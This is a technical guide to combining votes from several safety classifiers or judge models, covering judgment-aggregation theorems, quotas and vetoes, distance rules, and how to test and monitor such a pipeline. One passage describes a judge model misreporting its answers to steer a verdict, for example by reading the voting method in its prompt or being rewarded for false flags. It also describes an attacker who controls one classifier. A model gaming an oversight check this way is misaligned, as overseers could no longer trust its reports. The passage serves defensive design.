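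These rules need data. Nagananda and colleagues estimated the base rates, reliabilities and losses from 60,000 simulated cases in one experiment and 2,500 in another. They note that a simpler rule, which picks the most probable answer regardless of the losses, can do slightly better when all mistakes are about equally serious, because it requires fewer estimates. *AGORA* (2026) presents a method that learns judges' weights from their scores alone. The more the judges differ in reliability, the more this method improves on a plain average, and the fewer items it needs to do so.

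False flag rates are especially hard to measure when they are low. Two false flags on 200 harmless replies give an estimated rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. If the classifier detects 60% of violations, a flag could multiply the odds of a violation by anything from 17 to 500.

The formula also assumes independent errors. If the votes were identical on half of all replies, three flags in the last table would mean a 6% chance of a violation, not 39%. It is safer to count how many labelled replies with one, two or three flags actually break the rule.

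### Keeping the probabilities

Many classifiers can return a probability instead of a yes or no. Turning it into a vote too early discards information needed for the decision. Suppose a reply has a 0.95 probability of passing each of ten checks. As votes, these are ten passes, and the pipeline sends the reply. If the checks are independent, the probability of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so there is a 40% chance that the reply breaks at least one rule. Depending on how the violations are related, the probability of passing all ten ranges from 0.50, if no reply ever breaks two rules at once, to 0.95, if replies always break all ten or none.

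Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, describe a version of sub-judgment voting for probabilities. The group first combines its members' probabilities for each premise, using only their probabilities for that premise. It then derives the probability of the conclusion from the combined premises and an estimate of how they are correlated. For the assistant, the panel would average its probabilities for P and for Q and then work out the probability that both hold. If P and Q are independent, the running example might look like this:

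| | P holds | Q holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

These answers produce the discursive dilemma when counted as votes, but the two calculations nearly agree when the answers are treated as probabilities: multiplying the averages for P and Q gives 0.54, and averaging the last column gives 0.51. A small difference remains because averaging doesn't preserve independence between statements, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes. The pipeline should send a reply only if the probability that it is safe exceeds $C/(1+C)$, where $C$ is how many times worse a false approval is than a false refusal. If $C$ is 100, the threshold is 0.99, and the reply stays blocked under either calculation.

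Dietrich and List also show that, under two conditions, the group's probability for each check must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every check. The conditions are that there are three or more logically unconnected checks, and that the group must be certain of anything all its members are certain of, including claims about several checks at once. They note that for yes-or-no judgments, similar conditions can leave only a dictatorship, in which the group copies one member.

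Requiring each classifier to have the same weight on every check is awkward if one is better at privacy and another at dangerous instructions. Suppose the first is certain that check P passes and check Q fails, and the second is certain of the reverse. Both are certain that exactly one check passes. If the first has a weight of 0.9 on P and the second has a weight of 0.9 on Q, the group gives each check a 0.9 probability of passing, so it is no longer certain that exactly one passes. Dietrich and List allow that such a consensus may be spurious, as Mongin argued. The weights can differ if the group has to preserve only shared certainties about single checks.

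Averaging can understate the risk when classifiers have independent evidence. Suppose that 1% of replies contain private data and that three classifiers each put the probability at 20% for a particular reply. The average is 20%, but each classifier's evidence multiplies the odds by about 25, so if the evidence is independent, the combined probability is over 99%. If all three are responding to the same string of digits, 20% is about right. The developer needs to measure how far the classifiers' errors overlap before choosing between averaging the probabilities and combining them as independent evidence. Both methods also need calibrated probabilities, which means that about 20% of the replies given a 20% chance of a violation contain one.

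### Choosing a quota for each check

The developer needs four figures for each check: how often replies break the rule, how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal, how often the classifiers correctly flag violations, and how often they correctly pass harmless replies. Suppose three classifiers each detect 80% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies. The formula then gives the following quotas.

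| | Private data | Dangerous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that break the rule | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a false approval, in false refusals | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cost ratio above which a veto is right | 140 | 1,409 |
| Flags needed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The veto on dangerous instructions would block many harmless replies. Among 100,000 replies, 100 of which contain such instructions, a majority would miss about 10 and a veto about 1. The veto would also block about 13,500 more harmless replies, raising the share of harmless replies that this check blocks from 0.7% to 14.3%. The veto is still the better choice under the formula, which adds up refusals one at a time and doesn't account for users abandoning an assistant that refuses one harmless request in seven.

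For that reason, the developer should also set a limit on false refusals for the whole pipeline and add up those caused by each check. If the total is too high, the developer should first lower the false flag rate of the classifiers that hold a veto. If three classifiers each held a veto and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies instead of 5%, together they would block 3% of harmless replies. Some quotas are also preferable because they guarantee that the adopted answers never contradict the decision rule.

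A single flag can also trigger another check instead of an immediate block. For example, two flags could block the reply, while a single flag sends it to a fourth classifier with the same error rates, which decides. If the fourth classifier's errors are independent of the others', the panel catches 97.3% of dangerous instructions and blocks 1.4% of harmless replies. This catch rate is close to the veto's 99.2%, with about a tenth as many false refusals, and only about one reply in seven needs the extra call.

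## Choosing an aggregation rule that cannot contradict itself

Some pipelines have to give reasons for their verdicts, for example to a user who appeals or to an auditor. As the running example showed, a majority vote on every statement can produce a record in which both checks pass and the verdict is still "block". A developer can rule out such records only by giving up some other property that a fair vote seems to need.

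### The theorem of List and Pettit

List and Pettit considered groups of two or more voters who judge P, Q, the combined statement "P and Q", and its negation. For the assistant, "P and Q" means "send" and its negation means "block". Each voter's own answers follow the decision rule. List and Pettit set three conditions for the method of combining the votes:

- **Universal domain:** the method works for every possible combination of such voters.
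- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if voters swap their answers with one another.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and the same votes lead to the same answer whatever the statement is.

They set three more for the group's answers:

- **Completeness:** the group adopts each statement or its negation.
- **Consistency:** the group never adopts both.
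- **Deductive closure:** the group adopts every listed statement that follows from the ones it has adopted.

The theorem is that no method meets all six. The running example proves this for three voters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a statement can determine whether the group adopts it. P, Q and "block" each have two votes, so the group must adopt all three or none. If it adopts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply "send", which contradicts "block". If it adopts none, completeness requires it to adopt "send", but "send" implies P, which it has not adopted.

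The same argument works for larger odd panels if we add pairs of voters in which one accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both, because the three counts stay equal. In an even panel, half the voters can favour "send" and half "block", so the group must adopt both or neither.

The proof does not depend on majority voting, so it also rules out requiring two thirds or any other share of the votes. Systematicity is the most debatable condition. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, divides it into independence, which means that the answer on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and neutrality, which means that the same rule applies to every statement. A safety team may not want neutrality, since it makes "block" as hard to adopt as "no private data".

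### Scores and other many-valued answers

Judge models often give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and combined scores can contradict each other in the same way. In the earlier GDP example from Dietrich and List, GDP is the product of the other two figures, but if each figure is combined by taking the average or the median of the estimates, the combined GDP may not equal the product of the other two combined figures.

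| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

The medians conflict as described earlier, and the averages for productivity and workers multiply to 3,090 billion instead of 3,016 billion. A panel would have the same problem if it scored the likelihood and the severity of a harm and published their product as a risk score.

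Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 covers any set of questions in which three or more answers can be jointly impossible even though any smaller selection of them is possible. For such questions, no method has all of these properties:

- **Universality:** it accepts any combination of consistent voters.
- **Collective rationality:** its results are always consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it treats all voters alike.
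- **Pairwise neutrality:** if the group splits into two camps, each with its own full set of answers, and one camp wins, that camp would also win if the two exchanged answers.
- **Issuewise independence:** the result on each question depends only on the answers to that question.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if a voter switches to the group's result, the result doesn't change.

Dietrich and List consider the last two the most open to challenge. Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the voters answer 10 and half answer 20, the average is 15, but the average rises above 15 if one voter switches from 10 to 15.

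Giving up that property solves the problem for a rubric whose total is a plain or weighted sum, because the average of the totals always equals the total of the averages. The same is not always true of medians. If three judges score two criteria (5, 0), (0, 5) and (4, 4), the criterion medians add up to 8, but the median of the three totals is 5. A developer who publishes both criterion scores and a summed total should therefore average the judges' scores, after rejecting any outside the scale.

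### The ways out

For yes-or-no answers, the main ways to avoid contradiction give up the following conditions.

| Method | Condition given up | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on P and Q and derive the verdict | Independence | Send |
| Vote on the verdict and publish no reasons | Completeness | Block, with no reason |
| Require more than two thirds for every answer | Completeness | No answer on anything |
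| Let any classifier veto P, Q or "send" | Neutrality | Block, citing both checks |
| Adopt the most common complete set of answers | Independence | Three-way tie |
| Adopt the set closest to all the voters | Independence | Three-way tie |
| Decide the questions in a fixed order | Independence | Depends on the order |
| Let one chosen classifier settle conflicts | Anonymity | That classifier's answers |

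The last method has a precedent in companies. List and Pettit note that directors often have implicit authority to keep the organisation's positions coherent. The method makes sense for a pipeline only if one classifier is clearly better than the others.

### Deriving the verdict from the checks

Sub-judgment voting avoids the contradiction because it doesn't count votes on the verdict. This holds for any quotas on the checks, so a developer can raise them without making the published reasons contradict the verdict. The number of false approvals and false refusals still depends on the decision rule and the classifiers.

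Developers must choose questions whose majority answers cannot contradict one another. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) shows that majority voting on the premises (here, the possible answers to the questions) avoids contradictions if the number of voters is odd and no three or more premises form a contradiction that disappears when any one of them is removed. A safety checklist can easily break this second condition. Suppose it asks whether a reply contains a phone number, whether it contains an address, and whether it contains contact details of either kind. If one classifier finds only a phone number, another finds only an address and the third finds neither, the majority answers are no, no and yes, which contradict one another. The developer should vote on the two specific questions and derive the answer to the general one, or vote only on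 the general one.

In Dietrich and Mongin's contract case, a court would reject a legal doctrine that every judge accepts if it voted on the contract, the breach and the liability and derived its position on the doctrine from those three answers. The assistant's decision rule should therefore be part of the code, so that the panel's answers cannot overturn it.

Finally, the answers to the checks must always determine the verdict. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* treats this as a separate requirement because a method can be consistent and still leave some conclusions undecided.

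### Publishing fewer answers

A panel that votes only on the verdict can't contradict its reasons because it gives none. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, suggests that voting only on the verdict may be enough in law but not for aggregation problems in general. A pipeline that has to delete private data or answer an appeal needs the reasons as well as the verdict.

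Slavkovik describes an extension that fixes the verdict first and then looks for the reasons that best fit the votes. In the running example it blocks the reply, but "private data only" and "dangerous instructions only" fit the votes equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. An accurate notice would state that the classifiers objected on different grounds.

Another option is to publish only answers with strong support. Call a set of statements a minimal contradiction if the statements can't all be true, but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. For the assistant the largest is P, Q and "block", which has three members. If the largest minimal contradiction has $k$ members, a quota above

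$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the votes guarantees consistency. The reason is that fewer than $1/k$ of the voters then reject any one of the $k$ statements, so the voters who reject at least one of them can't make up the whole panel. At least one voter would have to accept all $k$, which no consistent voter does. When $k$ is 2, a simple majority is enough.

List and Pettit's version of this result took $k$ to be the total number of statements put to the vote, which can set the threshold far higher than necessary. If a pipeline makes ten unrelated decisions, each with two checks and a verdict, their formula requires more than 29/30 of the votes. But the largest contradiction still has only three statements, so requiring more than two thirds is safe. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* credits this sharper result to Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*.

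A majority above two thirds requires all three classifiers in a panel of three, or four in a panel of five. If each classifier is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the panel of three leaves each check undecided 48% of the time, and the panel of five 26% of the time. With ten checks that must all pass, the largest contradiction involves eleven judgments, so any panel of up to eleven classifiers has to be unanimous. List and Pettit warn that a group bound by such a rule could end up in "a state of suspended animation". A pipeline has to return a result, so it needs a default for undecided replies, and that default may determine many of the results.

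### When vetoes are the only consistent quotas

The 2007 paper also allows a different quota for each statement. Suppose the panel of $n$ classifiers adopts P if it gets at least $a$ votes, Q if it gets at least $b$, and "send" if it gets at least $c$, and adopts the opposite of any statement that misses its quota. Each quota is between 1 and $n$.

If P gets exactly $a$ votes and Q exactly $b$, as few as $a+b-n$ classifiers may accept both. Those classifiers must be enough to adopt "send", so $c \le a+b-n$. In the other direction, "send" may get exactly $c$ votes from classifiers that are also the only ones to accept P. They must be enough to adopt P, so $c \ge a$, and by the same argument $c \ge b$. These inequalities can all hold only if

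$$a = b = c = n$$

So if the panel must always reach an answer, and each answer must depend only on the votes on that question, the only consistent quotas give every classifier a veto over each check and over sending. Like any veto, this leads to more false refusals.

When the rule is "block only if every condition holds", the same calculation has the opposite effect. Every classifier must find every condition before the pipeline can block, so a single lenient classifier can release the reply. Deriving the verdict from the voted conditions is safer for that rule.

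### Choosing a complete set of answers

Some methods compare whole sets of answers instead of counting votes on each question. The simplest picks the set that the most voters gave, which is always consistent because a voter gave it. In the running example, each classifier gives a different set, so all three sets tie. Long checklists make matching sets rare. In the earlier example of three classifiers with competence 0.9 and ten checks, at least two of them give the fully correct set on only 28% of replies.

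This method can also approve a reply in which most classifiers found the same fault. Suppose five classifiers each check a reply for dangerous instructions, private data and defamation. Two find nothing. The other three find dangerous instructions, but one of them also finds private data, another also finds defamation, and the third finds all three faults. The most common set of judgments is "no faults, send", which two classifiers returned, while each other set came from only one. The reply is therefore sent, even though three of the five classifiers found dangerous instructions.

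A distance rule uses partial agreement too. It counts the answers on which two sets differ, which is called the Hamming distance $H$, and chooses the consistent set $J$ with the smallest total distance from the voters' sets $J_i$:

$$\min_J \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(J, J_i)$$

Only four sets of answers to P, Q and the verdict are consistent with the assistant's rule.

| Possible result | Distance to classifier 1 | Distance to classifier 2 | Distance to classifier 3 | Total |
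|---|---|---|---|---|
| P yes, Q yes, send | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| P yes, Q no, block | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| P no, Q yes, block | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| P no, Q no, block | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three classifiers' own sets tie at 4, so the tie-break decides whether the reply goes out. A developer can easily choose the tie-break by accident. For example, a program that tries the sets in table order and keeps the first minimum will send the reply. The developer should write the tie-break down as a safety decision, such as "if any set tied for the minimum blocks the reply, block it".

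With three classifiers and two checks, every discursive dilemma produces this tie. Each of the tied sets overturns one of the three majorities. The distance rule would overturn the one with the smallest margin, but all three margins are 2 to 1. Larger panels can avoid the tie. Suppose three of seven classifiers accept both P and Q, two accept only P and two accept only Q. P and Q each pass 5 to 2, while "block" wins only 4 to 3, so the distance rule overturns "block" and sends the reply. If instead two accept both, three accept only P and two accept only Q, the weakest majority is the 4 to 3 vote for Q, so the rule overturns that vote and blocks the reply for private data.

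The developer can also count a disagreement about the verdict $w$ times as much as one about a check. The totals in the running example then become $2+2w$ for sending, $3+w$ for each set with one failed check, and $4+w$ for the set with two. The rule sends the reply if $w$ is below 1 and blocks it if $w$ is above 1. If $w=1$, so that every answer counts equally, sending and blocking are tied. At $w=0$ the rule is the same as sub-judgment voting, and a large enough $w$ always preserves the majority's verdict.

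Slavkovik questions whether every answer should count equally, since some are logically tied to others, and describes two alternatives. Applied to the running example, they give opposite verdicts:

- The geodesic distance counts steps between neighbouring consistent sets, where two sets are neighbours if no other consistent set contains everything they agree on. Going from "both pass, send" to "Q fails, block" changes two answers but takes one step. The totals are 2 for sending, 3 for each set with one failed check and 4 for the set with two, so the pipeline sends the reply.
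- Reversal scoring gives each answer a weight equal to the number of answers its voter would have to change in order to reverse it, and chooses the set with the most weighted agreement. The sets with one failed check score 9 each and the other two score 8, so the pipeline blocks the reply.

Both measures are reasonable, but neither was designed to account for false approvals. The choice between them affects which error the system makes, even when a developer chooses for mathematical elegance.

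### Deciding in a fixed order

A pipeline can also decide the questions one at a time, by majority vote unless earlier answers already determine the result. If it starts with P and Q, the running example ends in "send". If it starts with the verdict and then takes P, it adopts "block" and "no dangerous instructions", so it must conclude that the reply contains private data. If it takes Q straight after the verdict, it must conclude that the reply contains dangerous instructions. Swapping P and Q in a configuration file would therefore change the reason the user receives.

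*The Condorcet set*, a paper on majority voting over connected propositions, shows that the order of the questions affects the result exactly when separate majority votes on all of them would be inconsistent. A developer can therefore find the affected replies by testing the separate majorities for a contradiction, and send those replies to a further check.

### When the classifiers line up

Majority voting on every statement is safe if the panel's disagreements have a simple enough structure. List calls this unidimensional alignment. It holds if the voters can stand in a line such that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. For example, classifiers may differ only in how strict they are:

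| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: no dangerous instructions | yes | yes | no |
| Q: no private data | yes | no | no |
| Verdict | send | block | block |

In an odd panel, the voter in the middle of the line is always on the majority side, so the majority answers match that voter's own answers, which are consistent. List also proved that if the votes always have this structure, majority voting is the only method that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives complete, consistent and deductively closed results. The one exception is that it leaves exact ties open in even panels.

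The classifiers in the running example can't be ordered along a line so that, on every judgment, the yes votes are on one side and the no votes on the other. Classifier 3 disagrees with the other two on P, so it would have to be at one end. Classifier 2 would have to be at an end because of Q, and classifier 1 because of the verdict, but a line has only two ends. Classifier 2 is stricter on Q and classifier 3 is stricter on P, so no single scale of strictness describes the panel.

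Alignment is sufficient for consistent majority answers, but not necessary. If three of five classifiers accept both P and Q, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q, the panel isn't aligned, but its majority answers, P, Q and "send", are consistent. Dietrich and List give a similar condition for scores. The medians are consistent if, in every pair of judges, one scores at least as high as the other on every question, including the total.

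A developer could guarantee alignment by running one model at three levels of strictness, each applied uniformly to every check. The published answers would never conflict, but they would always match the middle level's, so the other two would add nothing. A varied panel is better at catching errors but less likely to be aligned. Giving up universal domain is therefore a poor design goal, although alignment helps explain why some panels rarely contradict themselves.

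### When a voter gains by misreporting

Under sub-judgment voting, classifier 2 in the running example could change the outcome to match its verdict by giving a false answer. It finds private data but no dangerous instructions, so it votes to block the reply, but the reply goes out. If it also falsely reported dangerous instructions, P would fail 2 to 1 and the pipeline would block the reply. The published reason would then be dangerous instructions, which classifier 2 did not find.

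Dietrich and List say a voter can manipulate a result they disagree with if they could move it towards their own answer by giving a false report on any question. Their Theorem 2 states that a method that accepts any consistent set of answers can prevent this only if it satisfies issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Without independence, a voter can influence one answer by lying about another, as classifier 2 does. Without reinforcement monotonicity, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about the question itself. For example, if three judges think a reply deserves scores of 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2. The third judge can raise the average to 2.33 by reporting 5, but the median stays at 1.

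Theorem 3 follows from the first two theorems. When three or more answers are connected, no method that prevents manipulation can also satisfy universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. This does not rule out vetoes on P, Q and "send", because they are not neutral. Under vetoes, a classifier that judges a reply should be blocked can already block it, and one that judges it should be sent can't override another classifier's veto.

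Whether a voter gains by misreporting also depends on its preferences. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* assumes that voters prefer the full set of results to be as close as possible to their own answers. By that measure, classifier 2 gains nothing by misreporting, because the result differs from its true answers in two places either way. It gains only if its preferences give more weight to the verdict than to the reasons.

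An ordinary classifier with fixed weights doesn't adjust its answers to the voting method, so misreporting is not a concern by default. It could become one in several ways:

- A developer might train a classifier on whether the whole pipeline reached the right verdict. Flagging P in order to stop a reply that fails Q would then earn a reward, even though the answer on P is false.
- A judge model might read in its prompt how the pipeline combines votes, and choose its answers to get the verdict it prefers.
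- An outside supplier might tune a classifier to raise or lower the number of blocked replies.
- An attacker might control one member of the panel.

Dietrich and List note that voters' behaviour depends on what they know about each other's answers and on whether they value truthfulness for its own sake. The developer can reduce the risk by training and assessing each classifier on its answers to each question, and by leaving the voting method and the other votes out of its prompt. These steps don't stop an attacker who already controls a classifier.

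### How hard the rules are to compute

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* classifies the main tasks by how quickly the work can grow with the number and length of the statements. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP-complete problems have solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time, but no known method finds them that quickly in every case. Researchers believe the other two classes in the table are harder still.

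| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Apply a majority or other quota to each statement | Polynomial time |
| Vote on the checks and derive the verdict | Polynomial time |
| Find the result of the Hamming distance rule | $\Theta_2^p$-complete |
| Decide whether a voter can gain by misreporting when the pipeline derives the verdict | NP-complete |
| Decide whether majority voting on a list of statements can ever be inconsistent | $\Pi_2^p$-complete |

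These results describe the worst case as problems grow, but most rubrics are small. If the checks determine the verdict, $m$ yes-or-no checks allow at most $2^m$ complete sets of answers. A program can try them all for two checks (4 sets), ten (1,024) or twenty (about a million), but 57 checks allow up to about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$, which is too many to try.

A simple decision rule makes the distance rule easier to compute. Under "block if any check fails", the majority answers contradict each other only when every check passes by majority vote but most classifiers would still block. The distance rule then only has to compare the majority for "block" with the weakest majority for a pass, and overturn the smaller one. Long policies that mix "and", "or" and exceptions may need a general solver. The proof in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows how to write the problem as an integer program,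 a standard form that such solvers accept.

Hardness could also help, since it might stop a voter from working out which false answers to give. The paper cautions against relying on worst-case results for protection. A small rubric gets no such protection, because an attacker who controls one of the assistant's three classifiers has only three other consistent sets of answers to try.

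## Testing the pipeline and watching it in use

The error rates in the earlier examples all follow from an assumed competence, usually 0.8. A developer can replace that assumption with measurements in six steps:

1. Store every classifier's answer to every question.
2. Compute the results of both sub-judgment voting and verdict voting from those answers.
3. Have people label a random sample of replies, plus every reply on which the two procedures disagree.
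4. Measure accuracy on each question as well as on the verdict.
5. Decide what happens to ties, missing answers and disputed replies.
6. Repeat the test after any change to a model, a prompt or the decision rule.

### Storing the votes

For each reply, the log should record every answer, every missing answer, and the versions of the models, prompts and rule used. The developer can then try a new quota or decision rule on old replies without calling the models again, although testing a new model or prompt requires new votes.

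The majority label alone is not enough, because the separate votes are needed to see how much a result depends on the judge. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a patch meant to restore the safety of fine-tuned models and had three judge models label the responses. All three gave the same label on only 22.4% of 275,966 items. When Han and Takahashi rescored the responses with one judge at a time, the patch's measured effect on safety sometimes changed from a gain to a loss.

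### Choosing the replies to label

Suppose the assistant's pipeline has handled 10,000 replies, 5% of which fail exactly one check, and its three classifiers each have a competence of 0.8 and err independently.

| | False approvals | False refusals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-judgment voting | 47 | 1,873 | 80.8% |
| Verdict voting | 34 | 2,807 | 71.6% |
| No classifiers, send everything | 500 | 0 | 95.0% |

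The classifier in the last row has the highest accuracy but is the worst safety filter, so the developer should always report false positives and false negatives separately.

The next table sorts the same replies by what the two procedures do with them. Because of rounding, the unsafe replies add up to 499 instead of 500.

| | Replies | Unsafe replies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both procedures send | 6,727 | 34 |
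| Only sub-judgment voting sends | 946 | 12 |
| Both procedures block | 2,327 | 453 |

Labelling the 946 disputed replies is enough to compare the two procedures, because they treat all the others alike, but it doesn't show whether either procedure is safe. A developer who assumed that the agreed verdicts were right would conclude that verdict voting makes no false approvals, when it makes 34. Medical researchers call a similar shortcut discrepancy analysis, in which only patients with conflicting test results get a further test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts usually advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

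The developer has to find those 34 replies by random sampling, but a sample of 1,000 from all the traffic would contain only about three of them. It is more efficient to draw a separate random sample from each row of the table and scale up the results. If the developer labels 400 of the replies that both procedures send and finds two unsafe ones, each stands for about 17 replies, which gives an estimate of 34. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 120, so this row needs a larger sample than the others. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of safe replies as unsafe, they will also add about four false alarms to the two real cases. A second person should therefore check every reply that the first one marks unsafe.

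Forgetting to scale sample counts up to the full set of replies can badly distort the result. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial misuse, checked its judge model on samples in which the judge had labelled about half the items as successful attacks. In these samples, the judge found 91.5% of the true successes and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the failures. If the judge labelled only 10% of all replies as successes, each miss in the sample would stand for nine times as many replies as each hit, and the judge would find only about 54% of the true successes across all replies.

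The human labels can run into the discursive dilemma too. In *FinSafetyBench*, three annotators judged whether each request was harmful and whether the reply gave harmful help. An attack counted as successful only if both answers were yes. According to the appendix, a majority vote settled the final label, which could mean a vote on each question or a vote on the annotators' overall verdicts. To avoid building the dilemma into the test set, a developer can store each annotator's answers separately and have the annotators discuss any item on which the two procedures give different labels.

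Extra labels are most useful near the boundary that most affects the results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a manual review of 100 random outputs from a safety judge and recommends also sampling cases on the border between safe answers and failures to refuse. These cases help clarify a vague question, but the developer should leave them out of the overall error rates unless they are weighted correctly.

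### How many unsafe replies a test needs

A pipeline may block every unsafe reply in a test and still let some through in use. If it fails on a share $p$ of unsafe replies, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if a test of 300 unsafe replies produces no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 unsafe replies, again with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number for 1% as 299.

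The bound applies to each kind of violation separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that researchers can use the rule for subgroups of patients, such as an age group. If the 300 unsafe replies are split equally among ten kinds of private data, the bound is 1% overall but 10% for passport numbers alone.

Kaur also stresses that the test items must be roughly independent and resemble the replies the system will check in use. Three hundred rewordings of one reply that contains a home address are closer to one item than to 300. Real replies are better, but if 5% of them are unsafe, the developer would have to label about 6,000 random replies to find 300 unsafe ones. If 0.1% are unsafe, the developer would have to label about 300,000. Most teams will therefore have to write some unsafe replies themselves, and those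 may be easier to catch than real ones.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good pipelines. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 300 unsafe replies without a failure. If the test allows one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, where n is the number of unsafe replies tested. With two failures it is about 6.3/n, so two failures in 630 replies support the same claim of a rate below 1% as none in 300. The same pipeline would pass this larger test 39% of the time. The assistant's pipeline would fail both tests, because under sub-judgment voting it lets through 9.3% of unsafe replies, or about 28 in 300. From that result, a developer could conclude only that the rate was between about 6% and 13%.

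Showing that a failure rate has improved takes more data than showing that it is low. Kaur calculates that 458 items without a failure multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by ten. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, even 520 clean items barely change the odds. Skilled attacks can help with such rare failures. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of risky systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign is as much evidence that a system is acceptable as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts would be that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. An attack that works equally well on risky and acceptable systems gives no evidence about which kind a system is, however high its success rate.

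### Measuring each question separately

Classifiers can have high overall accuracy and still answer one question badly. *Autorubric* compares Gemini 3 Flash's grades for university chemistry answers with those of teaching assistants on 27 yes-or-no criteria. In one run, the model matched the human grades on 81.0% of judgments, but agreement on individual criteria ranged from 15.6% to 96.9%. Agreement was lowest on a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation, which the model awarded far more often than the teaching assistants did. The rubric had a separate criterion for a full explanation, so the model and the teaching assistants may simply have disagreed about whether a full explanation also counts as a partial one. The figures for individual criteria are rough because each criterion had only about 30 answers.

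On another criterion, the model matched the graders 93.1% of the time, but its kappa was 0. Nearly every student had met that criterion, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. This problem is extreme in safety checks, where two classifiers that each flag a random 1% of replies would agree 98% of the time.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement in their six-question study of judge models. They used 300 responses about regulated advice and automated decisions such as credit scoring, and 56 about overt harms such as violence. The table gives the judges' agreement on the English responses. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa.

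| Question | Advice: same answer | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: same answer | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Does it handle cultural details well? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

When rating the safety of advice, the judges gave the same answer about three quarters of the time, which was no better than chance. Most of them called nearly everything safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was much stricter. GPT-4o-mini gave every advice response the same safety answer in all six languages tested, so its answers were perfectly consistent but useless for telling safe responses from unsafe ones. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which judge was right.

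A developer's test set should include translations, rewordings and replies whose fault is an omission. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, labelled a one-sentence credit score prediction safe in English but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a disclaimer. The judge was also generally better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out.

The most important questions aren't necessarily the most reliable. *Autorubric* also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for research reports, applying each one to three AI systems.

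| Importance of the criterion | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Nice to have | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| Supporting point | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| Core finding | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least on the minor criteria, but they agreed no more often on core findings than on supporting points. In three quarters of their disagreements, Gemini passed a criterion that Claude failed. A consistent difference in strictness like this is easier to correct than random disagreement, for example by rewording the question or changing the quota.

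### Testing whether each judge earns its place

The developer can use the stored votes to rerun the panel, leaving out one member at a time. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* did this with its three judges.

| Judge removed | Votes on which the other two tie | Kappa between the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 14.0% | 0.724 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 11.1% | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 0.579 |

The benchmark's developers conclude that all three judges are worth keeping because each breaks a substantial number of ties. They call GPT-5.4 the most stabilising of the three. Its pass rate of 53.6% lies between those of Claude (63.5%) and Gemini (41.7%), so removing it leaves only the most lenient and the strictest judges.

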